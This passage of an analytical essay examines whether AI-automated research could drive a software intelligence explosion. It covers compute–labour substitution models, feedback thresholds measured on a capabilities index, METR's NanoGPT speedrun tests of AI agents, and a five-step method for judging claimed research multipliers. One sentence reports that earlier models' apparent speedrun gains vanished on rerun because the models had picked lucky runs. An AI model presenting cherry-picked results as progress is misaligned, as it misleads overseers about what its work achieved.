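The best answer to this argument is to count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If useful experiments need about 1% of the compute of the largest training run, they have become more expensive as those runs have grown. A laboratory may be able to afford no more of them than it could ten years ago, so the ratio of experiments to labour may have changed little. This also explains why laboratories keep spending so much on chips as chips get cheaper. If labour and compute are complements and the need for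 compute were fixed, compute's share of the budget would fall. The weak point of this answer is its assumption that smaller experiments are of little use, since the small models in *DataDecide* ranked many datasets well with far less than 1% of the target compute.

Where better thinking enters the formula is a more basic issue for experiment choice. Forethought counts all of researchers' skill as labour, so its cap holds however smart the added researchers are. The AI Futures Model caps the gain from coding labour, but taste multiplies that cap. Its modellers' 90% interval for progress with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. An experimenter who needs half the runs for the same result saves compute, so the AI Futures treatment fits experiment choice better. The cap on labour then rises with the value of each run, which has its own limits.

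Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that full automation would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The estimate is based on surveys of researchers, a list of specific improvements and a Cobb-Douglas model (the CES function with $\rho = 0$), which puts no upper limit on the speedup from adding labour. With equal weights, an eightfold speedup requires 64 times as much labour, and a 32-fold speedup requires 1,024 times as much.

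The five employees whom Forethought interviewed in 2024 disagreed similarly, with estimates of the speedup from better experiment design alone ranging from 10% to a factor of 5. In the thousand-change example, the best two-round plan gets 2.76, and an equal split would need 5.3 times as many runs to match it. A fivefold speedup would therefore not require superhuman skill if researchers currently spread their runs evenly. An estimate of 10 to 15% makes sense if they already drop weak ideas early and retest strong ones. The interviewees may have disagreed less about what is possible than about how good current practice is.

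### Evidence from budgets

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from AI companies' past choices in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* A company that minimizes its costs under the CES formula will choose compute $C$ and labour $L$ so that

$$\ln\frac{C}{L}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the price of compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. A cap exists only if $\sigma$ is below 1.

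The same budgets can support opposite conclusions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much per researcher. This gives a $\sigma$ of 2, so compute and labour are strong substitutes and there is no cap. Now suppose the largest training runs also grew 100-fold. The number of near-frontier experiments per researcher hasn't changed, although each has become ten times more expensive relative to wages. Using experiments instead of compute as the input therefore gives a $\sigma$ of 0, which means each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments and extra labour alone achieves nothing.

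Whitfill and Wu's two models, which gave opposite results, differ in just this way. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice as much of both.

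### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues also avoid specifying the whole formula by estimating how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. A 1% increase in effort eventually brings a 1% increase in efficiency.
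- Raising efficiency by a factor of 2.7 (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm) adds about 6.5 ECI points.
- If each point raises research effort by a proportion $x$, the feedback sustains an acceleration when $1\times6.5\times x$ is greater than 1, so $x$ has to exceed about 15%.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also expect the gain per point to be rising.

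The conclusion is sensitive to the first input. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate, covering the whole development process, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With effort still tripling, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. A twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, comes to only 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. In a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and conclude that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

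A cap on labour would limit how long such an acceleration could last. At 15% a point, about 15 points would multiply research effort tenfold. If the cap is also tenfold, the gain per point must fall towards zero well before the 15th point, unless the laboratory gets more compute or more value from each run.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI systems are getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview's decisions beat human researchers' 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. A win rate doesn't measure how much more valuable the better decisions were, so converting it into a taste multiplier requires further assumptions.

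### What agents gain per dollar

The NanoGPT speedrun is a test in which the cost of human effort is known. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to METR (2026), four of the recent records were credited to AI agents.

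In July 2026, METR compared how much people and agents improve the record per dollar. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together made a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours. An AI model's estimates for all the records, scaled up to match what the contributors reported, came to around 16 hours per 1% improvement. METR valued this time at \$150 an hour and rounded the result to \$2,500 per 1% improvement. The figure leaves out compute, but each of the two contributors had spent only \$3,000 to \$4,000 on it across all their records. One of them said ideas were the bottleneck, not compute.

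METR then let agents based on six models work on a record from March 2026, with 32 H100 chips and up to \$10,000 per run. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a human would achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than people at budgets below this horizon and worse at budgets above it.

Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1.5% and had a horizon of \$3,300. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and had a horizon of \$2,300. At METR's estimated rate, human contributors would have improved it by about 4% for \$10,000. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions, because the models had picked lucky runs.

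The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$120 | \$160 |
| \$2,500 | \$3,300 | \$2,300 |
| \$10,000 | \$14,400 | \$9,400 |

The agents had plenty of compute, so their weakness was mainly in the changes they proposed. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" but would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 found the best of these, a rewrite of how the program loads its data, by studying how long each training step took.

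AI experimenters look much better in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute of the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, but the starting point probably matters too. METR estimates that each 1% improvement cost about \$200 early in the speedrun, when contributors mostly imported known techniques, and about \$2,500 later. Knowledge of the literature helps on a task that nobody has optimized. After heavy optimization, most of the easy gains are gone, and agents may also have used up the kinds of improvement they are good at finding.

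The later records also provide some evidence about tails. Together they cut training time by 57%, but none contributed more than 8%, as one would expect if most remaining ideas are small. This evidence comes from a single small model, though, and from a project too small to reveal gains that appear only at scale.

### How to judge a multiplier

Suppose someone claims that an AI system makes a laboratory's experiments ten times as productive. The claim can be checked in five steps.

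1. **Find out what the number multiplies.** In the thousand-change example, ten times the runs means 20 per change, which raises the benefit of an equal split's pick from 1.87 to 2.96. A tenfold saving in runs is therefore possible, while a tenfold benefit would be far above the 3.24 that perfect information is worth.
2. **Identify the baseline.** A system that looks five times as efficient as an equal split may only match a simple two-round plan. A fair comparison uses the best simple design that people could follow, with the same candidates, compute and starting point.
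3. **Find out which skill the gain comes from.** Each skill has a different limit and needs a different test, as the table below shows.
4. **Don't multiply gains that someone measured separately.** In the example, shared seeds improve the equal split's pick by a factor of 1.58, the two-round plan by 1.48 and good predictions by 1.34. Their product would give a pick worth 5.8, which is impossible because all three close the same gap to perfect information.
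5. **Convert the result to the whole laboratory.** Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimizes its costs, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of spending. If experiments take 60% of the budget, making every run worth 10% more raises research effort by about 6%. For large multipliers, this rule overstates the gain if labour and compute are complements.

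| Source of the gain | Limit that applies | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing runs | With normal benefits, at most $1/\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$ times the benefit of an equal split; the saving in runs depends on the gaps between candidates | A comparison with sequential halving or a two-round plan on the same candidates |
| Measuring | Halving the noise variance at most doubles the information in a run | Repeated seeds under the old and new methods |
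| Predicting | A share $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best candidate's benefit if no runs follow | Forecasts of the laboratory's own ideas, recorded before testing |
| Proposing | No general limit; it depends on the average, spread and tail of the new ideas | Thorough tests of a random sample of each proposer's ideas |

The tenfold claim passes the first step if it is about runs. Sharing seeds with a noise correlation of 0.9 would justify it, because this gives a pick worth 2.96, the same as ten times as many runs would. Predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.49, followed by 40 runs on each of the top 50 changes, would also justify it, but the two-round plan alone would not. A second factor of ten would raise the pick only from 2.96 to 3.21, so anyone who promises a much larger benefit after that has to show that the system proposes better ideas.
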